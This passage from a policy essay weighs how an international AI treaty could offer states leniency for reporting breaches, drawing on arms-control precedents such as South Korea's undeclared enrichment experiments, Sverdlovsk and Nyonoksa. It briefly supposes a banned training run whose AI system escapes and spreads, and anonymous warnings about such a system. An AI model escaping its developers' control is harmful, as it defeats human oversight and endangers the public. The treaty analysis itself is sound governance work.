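A promise of leniency could protect a government that breaks a ban on purpose. It might order a forbidden training run and, if the system escaped, report the run as the work of a few reckless scientists. South Korea's case shows how hard such a claim can be to check. The IAEA found that at least ten experiments related to laser enrichment had taken place there between 1993 and 2000. The government said it had known nothing about them and that about 14 scientists had taken part with the approval of only the institute's president.

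Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) criticized the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, for repeating this explanation without comment and for not asking whether the work had a military purpose. The question was reasonable because, as Arms Control Today notes, South Korea had run a nuclear weapons program in the 1970s. But the amounts were tiny, and nothing in the IAEA's report shows that the government ordered the work.

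Aviation deals with this problem by denying leniency for deliberate violations and crimes. The FAA can investigate a pilot and decide what he intended, but governments rarely have that power over one another. A treaty could instead make leniency depend on things inspectors can verify, such as how soon the state reported, whether it stopped the work, and whether it handed over the system and its records. A state that had broken the ban deliberately might still meet those conditions, but it would have to give up the program to do so.

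### The stigma of the ban

Leniency might also make a breach look less serious, which matters for a ban like the BWC that relies heavily on shame. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a pardon need not do much harm when it covers only weapons from before the ban and requires their destruction. South Korea is a more relevant test because it had broken rules already in force. Its embarrassment shows that a state can escape punishment and still suffer damage to its reputation.

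Uneven leniency may do more damage. Global Issues contrasted the treatment of South Korea, an American ally, with that of Iran, which was being threatened with referral to the Security Council over its own undeclared nuclear work. The two cases differed in scale, but unequal treatment would be a problem for any AI agreement. If Chinese officials expected leniency only for American laboratories, or American officials expected it only for Chinese ones, a promise of leniency would not persuade them to report accidents.

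### When the whole program is secret

These rules help least when other governments do not know that the program exists. The 1971 agreement worked between states that already knew about each other's nuclear weapons, so a warning revealed only that something had gone wrong. At Sverdlovsk, even a confidential report would have drawn attention to Compound 19. After the Nyonoksa accident, Russia refused to accept that the duty to report applied to a secret weapon.

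An AI agreement could accept a warning alone from such states, whereas the 1986 convention also calls for the cause of the accident. A state would report that a dangerous system was loose and explain how to recognize and block it, without saying who had built it. In 1979 Moscow could similarly have told doctors to treat patients for inhaled anthrax without explaining where the spores had come from.

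Even that advice would have raised questions, since inhaled anthrax pointed to a cloud of spores. An anonymous warning about an AI system would likewise give intelligence agencies a lead. A state would be most likely to send one if it feared the system would do serious damage at home.
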